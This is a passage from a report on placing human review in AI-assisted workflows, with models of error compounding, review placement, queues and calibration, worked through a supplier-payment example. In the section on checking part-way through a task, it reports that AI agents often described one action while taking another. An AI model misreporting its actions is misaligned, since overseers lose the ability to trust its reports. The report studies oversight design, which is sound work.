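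*Homogenization and Clustering as a Non-Statistical Methodology to Assess Multi-Parametrical Chain Problems* (Freiesleben and Guérin, 2015) compares inspection with process monitoring and allows for missed defects. Inspection lowers output because it removes bad items, while monitoring keeps output up by preventing them. A rule that rejects unverified account numbers would similarly keep the error out of the supplier record. The model charges the maker for each defective item a customer returns, at its production cost plus a premium for lost goodwill. That would badly understate the loss from a wrong payment, since an invoice may cost cents to process while the misdirected sum runs to thousands of dollars.

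### How errors compound along a chain

If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. Five steps at 99% are all right about 95% of the time. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that a hundred steps at 99% are all right only about 37% of the time, even though the average case has 99 right steps. To get 95% of its 100-step cases entirely right, a firm would need each step to be right 99.95% of the time.

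A score that averages over steps can be high even when the final answer is wrong. When Emadi tested a language model on school maths problems, 16% of its 50 chains of reasoning had at least 80% of their steps correct but still ended in the wrong answer.

The 37% figure is right only if the errors are independent of one another. If they all fall on the same 1% of invoices, perhaps because those invoices are illegible, 99% of cases come out right. The calculation also counts every error as a failed case. An agent that opens the wrong email and then finds the right one has made a mistake that doesn't affect the payment.

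Whether a 100-step chain needs several checks depends on the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer looks at the case after every ten steps, and finds and corrects 80% of the blocks that contain an error. The whole chain is then right about 82% of the time. A single reviewer at the end who catches 80% of the faulty chains and corrects everything wrong with them would get 87% right, with a tenth as many reviews. The ten checks do worse because a faulty chain often has errors in several blocks, and the reviewer has to catch them all.

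However, the reviewer at the end has to check 100 steps at once, and 63% of the cases need correcting. If this difficulty lowers the catch rate below about 72%, the ten checks do better. The case for spacing reviews along a chain therefore depends on short stretches being easier to check than long ones. This is plausible, but a firm would have to measure it.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

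Emadi mainly studies a different problem, which is how to tell which step caused a failure when the firm sees only the final result. For example, a company may know which payments were wrong and want to find out whether its software has become worse at reading invoices. The payment errors are imperfect evidence of this, because the matching step corrects some misread invoices, while some that the software read correctly are mishandled later.

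Emadi measures the blurring with a number η (eta), between 0 and 1. It is an upper limit on the share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step that survives each later step. After *k* steps, at most η*ᵏ* of the difference remains, so the signal fades exponentially. With η at 0.85, a fifth of it is left after ten steps and 0.03% after 50. To detect the fault from final results alone, the firm needs at least this many of them:

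**results needed = (1 − ε)² ÷ (Δ² × ηᵏ)**

Here Δ² measures how much the fault changes the mix of cases immediately after the faulty step, and ε is the combined probability of a false alarm and a missed fault that the firm will accept. Solved for distance, the formula gives the greatest distance from which a given number of results can reveal a fault, which Emadi calls the critical horizon.

In Emadi's example, a semiconductor plant has 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the plant can't assess its earliest stages without at least one intermediate check. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages and the final test is enough. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages when η is 0.85. Whether the plant needs an intermediate check therefore depends heavily on η, which it would have to estimate from how items move between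 quality grades at neighbouring stages. Emadi leaves better ways of estimating η to future work.

An intermediate check shortens the distance the signal has to travel, so the hardest step to assess is the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. If every step blurs the signal equally, spacing the checks evenly is best for this worst case. With *m* checks in *H* steps, the longest stretch is then *H* ÷ (*m* + 1), rounded up. With the plant's figures and η at 0.85, a 100-step agent would need two checks, after steps 33 and 66. In Emadi's simulation of 20 steps with three checks, even spacing had a worst-case error 40–47% lower than early, late or random placement.

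Steps often blur the signal by different amounts, and a greedy rule then gives the fewest checks. The firm assigns each step a loss of ln(1/η) and uses its sample size to set a limit on the total loss between checks. Working along the chain, it places each check as late as the limit allows. Suppose six steps have losses of 1, 1, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the limit is 5. The first two steps total 2, and adding the third would make 6, so the first check goes after step two. Steps three and four total exactly 5, so the second check goes after step four. The last two steps also total 5, and the final result serves as their check.

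Emadi's simulated chains closely matched the model's predictions. This match confirms the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly information fades in a real workflow, because the simulated chains followed the model's own assumptions.

None of this shows where review would prevent the most loss. Suppose the 100-step agent changes a supplier's account number at step 70 and releases the money at step 98. Checks after steps 33 and 66 are ideal for learning which steps tend to fail, but both come too early to stop this payment. Mandroli and colleagues found a similar divide in factory research, where studies of how to minimise inspection costs and studies of how to find the causes of defects had developed with little overlap.

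A check that exists only to find causes doesn't have to hold up the case. In Emadi's model, the firm can already read every intermediate step but doesn't know whether each one was right. Someone could judge that the next day for a sample of cases. A firm can therefore keep reviews that hold up the case for high-stakes steps and check samples from the other steps later. Fuller logs make this sampling possible, but someone still has to judge whether the logged steps were right.

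### One check at the end of a run

Checking less often also saves staff time, and Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how far a firm would take this. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can verify the output. The firm can also let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person verify only the last output. The AI may fail at any step, and if the result is wrong, it repeats the whole run until it succeeds. The expected time a person spends on the run is

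**time for one verification ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)**

where each *q* is the AI's chance of getting one step right. Adding a step to the run removes a separate task for the person but lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, on which the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the steps are handled separately, the fastest arrangement is for a person to do the first two by hand and verify the AI's work on the third, which takes 35.4 units of time. If the AI does all three in a single run, they take 15.6 units, even though an attempt succeeds 26% of the time and the person has to verify nearly four attempts on average. A person would be faster at the middle step if it were handled separately, but the AI does it because stopping for a person would break up the run.

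In a second example, the firm's best arrangement changes abruptly as the AI improves. At low quality the firm doesn't use AI. At higher quality it verifies the AI's work on one step, and above a quality of about 0.92 it combines both steps into one run. A small improvement in the AI could lead a firm to remove a person from a step, which is a good reason to review the workflow's safeguards after an upgrade. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in business processes documented by practitioners, AI carries out consecutive steps more often than expected by chance. This is consistent with their model, though firms may also automate neighbouring steps because the work is similar.

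The model leaves out losses from wrong outputs that pass human review. In its short-run version, the firm's cost is the person's time, and the AI retries until its output is right, so the person must recognise every wrong output. The long-run version adds wages and the cost of handing work between employees, but still leaves out these losses.

If the reviewer in the three-step example catches only 80% of wrong outputs, 37% of the accepted outputs are wrong, since most attempts are wrong to begin with. The time spent falls from 15.6 units to 9.9 because accepting a wrong output ends the retries, so careless review looks more efficient when time is the only measure.

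If the steps are handled separately and the manual work is assumed to be correct, about 2% of accepted outputs would be wrong, at a cost of 35.3 units. The single run saves about 25 units but produces an extra wrong output in roughly 35% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong output costs less than about 74 units. If the units are minutes, that is just under an hour and a quarter of one employee's time, and a misdirected payment will usually cost far more.

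Demirer and colleagues also assume that verifying the end of a long run takes no longer than verifying a single step. They say the same forces would operate if each extra step added a little verification time. For a payment, though, the added time could be large, because the reviewer has to trace the account number back to its source.

### The supplier payment in numbers

The supplier example, with invented numbers, shows how these considerations combine. A company makes 10,000 payments, of which 70 contain ordinary errors, such as a wrong amount, that cost 2,000 dollars each. Another ten have wrong bank details and cost 20,000 dollars each, because later invoices go to the same account until somebody notices. All ten are among the 300 payments that involve changed bank details. A review costs 4 dollars and catches 80% of the errors it covers, and an error costs nothing further once someone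 catches it.

For each arrangement, the total is the cost of the reviews plus the loss from errors that escape:

| Where people review | Cost of reviews (dollars) | Loss from escaped errors (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 0 | 340,000 | 340,000 |
| Every payment, just before release | 40,000 | 68,000 | 108,000 |
| Changed bank details only | 1,200 | 180,000 | 181,200 |
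| Both, if the reviewers' misses are independent | 41,200 | 36,000 | 77,200 |
| Both, if the second reviewer misses whatever the first missed | 41,200 | 68,000 | 109,200 |
| Every payment before release, with a 50% catch rate | 40,000 | 170,000 | 210,000 |

Reviewing only changed bank details avoids 160,000 dollars of losses for 1,200 dollars of work, or 133 dollars for each dollar spent. Reviewing every payment at release avoids less than 7 dollars for each dollar spent. A company with few reviewers should therefore start with the bank details. If it can afford the staff, reviewing every payment gives a lower total cost, because it also catches most of the ordinary errors that a check on bank details misses.

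This ranking depends on the share of errors the release reviewer catches. If that share falls to 50% while the check on changed details still catches 80%, reviewing every payment costs more than the targeted check. The two cost the same when the release reviewer catches about 58.5%. The release catch rate could plausibly fall to 50% because the release reviewer sees only one error in 125 payments, compared with one in 30 for the reviewer of changed details, and it may be harder to stay alert when errors are rarer.

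The value of having both checks depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the wrong bank details get past both. If the second reviewer misses everything the first missed, 20% get past, and the company has spent an extra 1,200 dollars without catching any more errors than review at release alone would. But the check on changed details costs so little that it pays for itself if it catches just 3% of the wrong details that the release reviewer would miss.

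A standard formula that Emadi gives for repeated estimates suggests that extra AI reviewers might add little. If any two estimates have a correlation of ρ (rho), then *W* of them are equivalent to *W* ÷ (1 + (*W* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is at most 1/ρ. In tests of a language model on school maths problems, the correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem was about 0.49, so any number of attempts was equivalent to at most about two independent ones. The figure could be different for reviewing payments, because these tests measured attempts at solving problems.

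The table's figures also hold only if the release reviewer can recognise a wrong account number. A reviewer who sees only the invoice and the amount catches no wrong bank details, and reviewing every payment then costs 268,000 dollars in total. Adding the check on changed details, which takes 1,200 dollars of work and looked wasted when both reviewers missed the same errors, reduces that total to 109,200 dollars, a saving of 158,800.

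An automatic rule could replace either review. To match the reviewer of changed details, a rule that costs nothing to run and blocks no legitimate payments would have to stop 79.4% of the wrong bank details, which would make it almost as good as the person. To match the release reviewer, it would have to stop 68.2% of the total loss, or 38.2% if that reviewer catches only 50% of errors. Rules can therefore replace people more easily where reviews are numerous and expensive than where they are few and the stakes are high. In practice, both rules and reviewers block some legitimate payments. If a reviewer wrongly holds 1% of correct payments and each delay costs 50 dollars, this adds 4,960 dollars to the cost of reviewing every payment and 145 dollars to the cost of reviewing changed details.

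Average cost is also a poor measure of operational resilience. Suppose the wrong bank details come from a software fault that corrupts all 300 changes in one batch out of 30 and none in the others. The average is still ten wrong details per batch, so the averages in the table don't change. But without review, the bad batch costs 6 million dollars in misdirected payments. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong details would reduce that to 1.2 million, and one who stops the whole batch after noticing the first few could prevent nearly all of it. A cap on payments to newly changed accounts would also limit the loss, even if nobody noticed the fault. A firm choosing between review positions should therefore calculate the cost of its worst plausible batch as well as the average.

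### Placement rules and where they fail

The models and the worked example suggest that a firm should put review before the workflow takes an action that cannot be reversed, before an error can spread to many cases, and where the reviewer has independent information. Each rule has exceptions, and the rules can conflict.

Reviewing before the point of no return matters because catching an error later recovers less of the loss. In the example, reviewing every payment just before release costs 108,000 dollars in total. If the same reviewers reviewed every payment just after release and recovered only 30% of the loss from each error they caught, the total would be 298,400 dollars.

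The rule fails when waiting does more harm than acting. A bank that suspects someone is emptying a customer's account should freeze it first and have a person review the freeze afterwards, since the bank can lift a freeze but may never recover the money. Even for ordinary payments, reviewing every one becomes more expensive than checking only the changed bank details if the delay from each review costs more than about 7.55 dollars in late fees or lost discounts.

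The second rule, reviewing before an error spreads, reduces the number of reviews needed. If a supplier sends 50 invoices a year, one 4-dollar review of its new account number protects all 50 payments. Checking the number at each release would cost 200 dollars.

Even a careful early review can't catch an error that enters later. For example, the supplier record may be correct, but a fault in the release software could swap two account numbers when it writes the payment instructions. Early review also fails if nobody can recognise the error until the process has run further. Emadi notes that some components can only be tested once they are part of the finished product. Similarly, a new fraud detection rule may look sensible to an analyst and still block thousands of legitimate payments when it goes live. Applying the rule to 1% of payments first, with an automatic stop if too many customers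 complain, would limit the damage without relying on the analyst's foresight.

The third rule, reviewing where there is independent information, may leave only one suitable point in the chain. Trippi mentions a defect that is easy to test for before the factory adds the outer casing and impossible afterwards. A request for a new bank account is similar, because the release screen may show only the approved account and not the email that requested it. If phoning the supplier when the request arrives raises the cost of reviewing a change from 4 dollars to 20 but also raises the catch rate from 80% to 95%, the total for checking only changed details falls from 181,200 dollars to 156,000.

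However, following this rule alone can put the review too late. The best independent evidence that a payment went to the wrong account is often the supplier's complaint that it hasn't arrived, and by then the money is gone. The company can sometimes get that evidence earlier by sending one dollar to the new account, phoning the supplier on the old number to ask whether it arrived, and holding the rest of the payment until the supplier confirms.

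## Models of how many cases to review, and how queues form

Once a firm has placed a review point, it needs an escalation rule to decide which cases stop there. Errors get through if too few cases stop, but stopping too many makes correct cases wait in a queue and leaves reviewers less time for the risky ones. The best number to stop depends on the risk in each case and how busy the reviewers already are.

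### When a case is worth reviewing

To decide whether to review a single case, a company can use the same test as for an extra check and add the cost of delay:

**chance the case is wrong × catch rate × loss from the error > cost of the review + cost of the delay**

In the supplier payment example, a review costs 4 dollars, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and an ordinary error costs 2,000 dollars. If the delay costs another dollar, the company should review any payment whose chance of being wrong is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.31%. For a wrong bank account, which costs 20,000 dollars, the threshold is 0.03%, or one in 3,200. For an error that would cost only 100 dollars, it is 6.25%.

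A single confidence cut-off therefore works badly when losses differ. If the company reviews everything below 95% confidence, it will check $100 errors that aren't worth the reviewer's time. It will also let through a change of bank details at 96% confidence, even though the risk is 128 times the threshold for that kind of error.

### What the confidence score has to mean

To use this rule, the company needs to know the chance that a case is wrong, which it usually gets from the software's confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 99 of every 100 cases scored at 99% are right.

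Suppose the software gives a group of payments a score of 99.9%, and an ordinary error in one of them would cost the company 2,000 dollars. The apparent risk of error is 0.1%, so the company skips the review. If only 99% of these payments are right, each review would have cost 5 dollars and prevented an average loss of 16 dollars. Over 10,000 payments, the miscalibrated score costs the company 110,000 dollars without any visible sign of a problem in the workflow.

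Software that reads invoices and bank statements is especially prone to this problem, because developers often measure its accuracy by the character. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that this treats a wrong letter in a paragraph the same as turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. The confidence a reviewer sees should apply to the item someone will act on, such as the whole amount or account number. A score that is perfectly calibrated for characters can still be far too high for account numbers. If the software reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 20-character account number wrong about 2% of the time.

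Lonkar also argues that a good average shouldn't make up for failures in critical fields, and that a test with no errors doesn't prove that the risk is zero. The paper is theoretical and reports no test results, but the second point matters a lot in practice. After *n* error-free cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the error rate for changes of bank details is below the 0.03% threshold, the company would need to check about 9,600 changes without finding an error. At the example's rate of 300 changes per 10,000 payments, that would take 320,000 payments. It would take even more if the cases weren't independent, as when many invoices come from one supplier and share a layout. For most companies, this is a good reason to review every change of bank details, whatever the score.

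Calibration isn't always necessary. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, note that a threshold only needs the score to rank risky cases below safe ones. If all errors cost about the same, a company can try different cut-offs on past cases and choose the best, even if a score of 90% really means 70%. But when losses vary, the company has to multiply the risk by the loss, so the score has to be calibrated.

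Even a calibrated score covers only the errors it was built to predict. It can show that the software probably read an email correctly, but not whether the email came from the supplier or a fraudster.

### How much to leave unreviewed

The threshold rule treats each case separately, but errors can also build on one another. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe failures that start in one layer of a system and spread to others, such as a poisoned document that leads to an action. A simple formula adds this effect to the cost of review. If *a* is the share of actions left unreviewed, the average cost per action is

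**T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + b·a)**

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing one action (not the catch rate), *h* is the average harm from an unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and *b* measures how strongly errors spread. The harm per unreviewed action rises with *a*, because an error is then more likely to pass into another step that nobody checks.

Multiplying out gives T = c + (h − c)a + bh·a². The slope of this curve is h − c + 2bh·a, and setting it to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

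**a = (c − h) ÷ (2bh)**

Suppose a review costs 4 dollars, an unreviewed action does 1 dollar of harm on average, and *b* is 3. The best share is (4 − 1) ÷ (2 × 3 × 1) = 0.5, which costs 3.25 dollars per action. Reviewing everything costs 4 dollars per action. Reviewing nothing costs the same, because the harm per action is then four times as large.

If the answer is zero or less, the firm should review everything, and if it is one or more, the firm should review nothing. When errors don't spread, *b* is zero and the cost is a straight line, so the cheapest choice is all or nothing, as in the factory models. Partial review is therefore worthwhile here because errors spread, even though all the actions carry the same risk.

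The share of actions a firm should review is sensitive to the model's inputs. If the harm per unreviewed action is 2 dollars instead of 1, the firm should review 83% of actions instead of half. If a review costs 7 dollars instead of 4, it should review none. The spread, *b*, is probably the hardest input to measure, because a firm would have to trace errors through several later steps. It may also have no data on what happens when most actions go unreviewed.

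The formula also assumes that reviewers never miss an error. If they catch only a share *k*, and the errors they miss spread like any others, the optimum changes as if the cost of a review had risen from *c* to *c* ÷ *k*. In the example, a catch rate of 80% raises the effective cost of a review to 5 dollars, so the firm should review 42% of actions instead of 50%, at a total cost of 3.67 dollars per action. Below a catch rate of about 57%, it should review none. The cheapest response to poor reviewers is therefore to use them less, even though they leave more errors in the system. A firm in that position needs better reviewers or a different control, such as a cap on payments.

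Another gap is that the formula gives the number of actions to review but not which ones. If all the harm came from 10% of actions and the software could identify them, perfect reviewers could remove it for 40 cents per action, far below the 3.25 dollars in the example. The formula also leaves out delay, which can be the largest cost.

### How a queue forms

Take a review desk that can handle 50 cases an hour. The simplest queue model treats the desk as one reviewer and assumes that cases arrive at random and take varying times to review. The average time from a case's arrival to a decision is then

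**1 ÷ (cases the desk can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)**

The average time is 6 minutes at 40 arrivals an hour and 30 minutes at 48. A 20% rise in arrivals makes the average five times as long because a desk working near capacity has little spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell. One case in 20 takes more than 18 minutes at 40 arrivals an hour, and more than 90 minutes at 48.

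This helps estimate the cost of delay in the threshold rule. An extra case also holds up those behind it. In this model, it adds a total of half an hour of delay at 40 arrivals an hour and 12.5 hours at 48. If each hour of delay costs 2 dollars, an extra case adds 1 dollar in delay costs on the quieter desk and 25 dollars on the busier one. The threshold for a 2,000-dollar error therefore rises from 0.31% to 1.8%. A payment with a 0.7% risk, the average for ordinary errors in the example, is worth reviewing on the quieter desk but not on the busier one.

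Uneven work makes the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

**ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average handling time**

Here ρ (rho) is the share of time the desk is busy, and *v* measures how much handling times vary. In the simplest model, *v* is 1. If cases arrive in bursts, a larger number replaces the constant 1 in the formula. For example, if invoices arrive in overnight batches and that number is 4, the average wait at 48 cases an hour rises from about 29 minutes to 72.

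Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can therefore save staff time and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the person misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it.

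On a very busy desk, AI shortens the wait instead. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the time saved outweighs the lost predictability, and at 0.9 tasks an hour the wait falls from about five hours to three. These results are calculated from invented figures, so they don't show how often real firms are in either position. But a firm should measure the time staff spend on repairs as well as on first reviews, because if it counts only the first 30 minutes, the AI appears to halve the work when it really saves 15%.

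### When a fault doubles the load

Now suppose a faulty update makes the model refer many cases it used to pass. Referrals to the desk double from 40 to 80 an hour for four hours, until engineers fix the model. The desk can handle 50 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 120 cases. Once referrals return to 40 an hour, the desk can clear only ten cases of the backlog an hour, so it needs 12 more hours to catch up.

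If the firm's impact tolerance requires normal service within 12 hours of the start of the disruption, the firm breaches it by four hours. The engineers fixed the fault in four hours, and every decision the model referred may have been correct. The review point caused the breach because payments had to wait there for approval.

A backlog can also form when the software works perfectly. If half the reviewers are ill, the desk can handle 25 cases an hour while 40 arrive, and the same 120 cases pile up over an eight-hour day. In systems of several agents, the load may rise much faster than staff can respond. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes, as one of the failures of concern, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

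Recovery depends mainly on spare capacity. A desk that can review 50 cases an hour but normally receives 48 would need 60 hours to clear the same 120 cases. If the desk could review 60 cases an hour and normally received 40, the fault would leave a backlog of 80, which it could clear in four hours instead of 12. A fifth more capacity therefore cuts the recovery time by two-thirds, but reviewers have nothing to review for a third of a normal day instead of a fifth. A manager who looks only at the cost per review would probably cut that spare time, although it keeps the service within tolerance.

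The 12-hour clearing time also assumes that the desk stays open continuously. If reviewers and suppliers both work eight-hour days, clearing the queue takes one and a half working days.

### How review effort changes with risk and congestion

So far, each review has taken about the same time and caught the same share of errors. In practice, reviewers can look longer at a suspicious case and hurry when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how they should divide their time if they want the lowest total cost. A reviewer should look at a case only if its risk is above

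**θ ÷ (κ × K)**

where θ (theta) is the cost of a minute of review, including the delay to other cases, κ (kappa) is how quickly review reduces the remaining risk, and *K* is the loss from an escaped error. Above the threshold, the best review time increases with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same number of seconds.

Suppose a missed error costs $2,000 and κ is 2, which means that a minute of review finds about 86% of errors. If a minute of review costs $4 on a quiet day, the threshold for review is a 0.1% risk of error, and a case with a 2% risk should get 90 seconds. On a busy day, when delays raise the cost of a minute to $24, the threshold rises to 0.6% and the same case should get 36 seconds. The reviewer's chance of catching an error in that case falls from 95% to 70%.

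Every reviewed case therefore ends up with the same remaining risk, equal to the threshold. On the quiet day, one reviewed case in 1,000 still goes out wrong, and on the busy day six in 1,000 do. Unreviewed cases also carry more risk on the busy day, because the threshold for review is higher.

Reviewers may be busiest when there are more errors. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate what happens when more cases are risky but the total number stays the same. In their example, the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9% and the average wait more than doubles, because risky cases take longer to review and come back more often. A faulty model could have this effect, and reviewers would then check less closely just as errors increased.

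The reviewers in the model hurry because doing so minimizes cost given the queue, not because of carelessness or automation bias, so training them to be more vigilant wouldn't solve the problem. To keep the catch rate constant, managers need to provide enough reviewers or reduce the number of cases. However, the result depends on *K* including the full loss. If staff are held responsible for the length of the queue and a different department bears the losses from escaped errors, they will hurry more than is optimal in the model.

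The model also assumes that nobody places errors on purpose, as fraudsters do when they keep invoices just below a threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making part of the selection random, so that no case is certain to avoid review. A firm could review a random 2% of the payments its rule would normally pass. These checks would also show whether the confidence score is still calibrated.

### How the reviewers' accuracy changes the load

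The number of cases a firm must review depends on how good the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In each audit, the system answered a question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence. A confidence threshold determined which answers to accept and which to send to a person. The researchers chose each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

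They didn't have people review the cases. Instead, they assumed that a person would get 90% of them right, and then repeated the analysis with other figures. The overall reliability is

**share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review**

Suppose the accepted answers are 75% accurate and the firm wants 80% accuracy overall. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the firm has to review a third of the cases. If they are right only 80% of the time, it has to review all of them, which triples the reviewers' workload.

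The increase was smaller but still large in the study by Chatrath and colleagues. When they lowered the assumed accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases sent for review rose from 53.0% to 76.3% across 496 combinations of a system and a reliability target. In 311 of these combinations, the threshold sent every case to a person, so the AI no longer decided any cases by itself.

A rise from 53.0% to 76.3% means 44% more cases, so a desk that receives 40 cases an hour would receive almost 58, more than the 50 it can handle. The queue would grow without limit, and reviewers would have a reason to hurry, which could lower their accuracy again. A firm that plans its staffing around an untested assumption of 90% may find that its review point can't deliver the reliability the firm promised at any workable speed.

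Accuracy after review differs from the catch rate because some of the cases sent for review were already right. If 60% were right and reviewers never change a correct answer, 90% accuracy after review requires a catch rate of 75%, and 80% accuracy requires 50%. In practice, reviewers sometimes change correct answers, so the catch rate would have to be higher.

The systems also differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy in the half used for choosing thresholds, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a 76% reliability target, however, the firm would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a firm that chooses the most accurate system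 could have more cases to review.

Coarse confidence scores can also make the review load jump. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so its threshold could move only in large steps. The review load was 33.6% for a reliability target of 71% and 100% for a target of 76%. A small increase in a firm's reliability target could therefore overwhelm its reviewers.

A confidence threshold wasn't clearly better than a simple category rule. Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person and using confidence only for the rest. People then had to review 48.9% of cases on average, slightly fewer than with confidence alone, because indeterminate answers were wrong more often. It seems reasonable to combine the two for payments as well, with a person checking every change of bank details and a score determining which other cases need review.

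These results come from clinical audits, and payments may have very different error rates. The study also counts every error equally and assumes reviewers are equally accurate whichever cases they receive, though the cases that confuse the software may also be the hardest for people. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide for a bank. The direction of the results is more dependable, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever accepted answers are less accurate than reviewed ones.

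### What to do when reviewers can't keep up

A firm with an overloaded desk can slow the automation, pause low-priority work, add reviewers or raise the threshold for review. The table applies each response to the four-hour fault, in which 80 cases an hour reach a desk that can handle 50.

| Response | Waiting at the desk after four hours | Further hours to clear the backlog | Main cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
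| No change | 120 | 12 | Referred cases are late |
| Run the automation at 62.5% of normal speed | About 0 | 6 | Every invoice may be late, including safe ones |
| Put the less urgent half of the referrals last | 120, all less urgent | 12 | Less urgent cases wait longest |
| Raise capacity to 80 an hour after two hours | 60 | 1.5 | Other work loses staff |
| Raise the threshold so that 30 of every 80 pass | 0 | 0 | 120 cases go out unreviewed |

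Slowing the automation moves the queue to the start of the workflow. This helps when the model is faulty, because the waiting invoices go through the repaired model, which refers only half as many to the desk. Recovery takes six hours instead of 12 if the software can run a quarter faster than normal after the repair. Slowing the automation also limits how many wrong decisions the faulty model can make, but it is a poor response when the service has to be fast for everyone, as with card payments.

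Pausing low-priority work can keep an important business service within tolerance while other services wait, but it doesn't reduce the backlog. The firm has to know which cases are urgent before the queue forms, and it has to label cases carefully. A change of bank details may look as if it can wait, but leaving it unapproved is safe only if the software also holds payments to the new account.

Adding reviewers is the fastest way to clear the backlog without giving up any checks, as long as the new reviewers are competent. Staff borrowed from another department may approve cases quickly but miss more errors. The firm may also need them to trace and recover payments that have already gone wrong. A firm can rely on extra reviewers only if it has trained them and given them access to the system in advance.

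Raising the threshold looks the most attractive option because it removes the queue at once and at no cost. It is reasonable when an ordinary event, such as the end of the month, has increased the number of cases and the score still works, because the 30 cases an hour that pass without review are the least risky of the 80. But if a faulty model caused the surge, the firm would be relying on that model's scores to decide which cases are safe.

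Skipping reviews to clear a queue may not reduce the total work. The desk spends 72 seconds on each case, while repairing a wrong payment takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, skipping a review saves staff time only when fewer than 7.5% of the skipped cases are wrong. Above that rate, the firm clears today's queue but creates a longer one for the repair team, which may include the same people.

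The response should therefore depend on why the queue has grown. If the software is behaving normally and the volume is high, the firm can raise the threshold for small, reversible payments and add staff for the rest. If the firm doesn't know the cause, it should slow or stop the automation until somebody has checked a sample of the new referrals. Checking 50 cases takes the desk one hour, during which about 30 more join the queue. The sample should show whether the model is referring more errors or just more correct cases.

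The firm also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time. If the software releases it automatically, cases will go through without review whenever the queue is long enough, and an attacker could create such a queue by sending thousands of doubtful invoices. If the software holds it, the same attacker can stop the service. For supplier payments, a sensible compromise would be to release small payments to long-standing accounts after a fixed time and hold any payment to an account that has recently changed.

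## Experiments on when people check and what they catch

Models of review need a catch rate as an input, and the supplier payment example mostly used 80%. In recent experiments, people reviewing AI systems' work caught roughly 40% to 60% of the errors. Researchers have also begun to measure how long people take to check an agent's work partway through a task.

### Checking part-way through a task

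Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise commercial AI agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. On four of the tasks, participants checked only when the agent had finished, which is how most current products are designed to be used. Seven of the eight disliked this, but one of them also said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job by hand.

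The agents' most frequent error was reporting one action and taking another. In one case the activity list showed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. An approver who reads only the agent's summary can't catch that kind of error.

When a result looked wrong, participants usually confirmed that it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the cause, corrected the agent at the faulty step, and waited while it redid the rest. They corrected the agent in 33 of 40 trials and missed an error in five.

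The researchers built a model on this sequence. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result at step *j*
- the chance that everything up to *j* is right × the shortest expected time to finish from there
- for each step *m* where the first error could be, the chance that it is there × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + the shortest expected time to finish from step *m* − 1).

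The user always checks the last step, so the calculation starts there and works backwards to find, for each earlier step, the best place to check next. In one example, the agent's chances of getting steps 1 to 5 right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% respectively, and each confirmation, diagnosis or redone step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

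Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The extra checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

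Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. This is some evidence that short stretches are quicker to check than long ones. The exact positions of the checks seem to matter less. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency. Similarly, Trippi found that slightly misplaced inspections cost a factory little.

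The experiment can't show whether these checks would reduce losses. Every task was reversible, so an error only made the participant wait. The model also assumes that people recognise a wrong result whenever they check, which wasn't always true of the first eight participants. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look closely.

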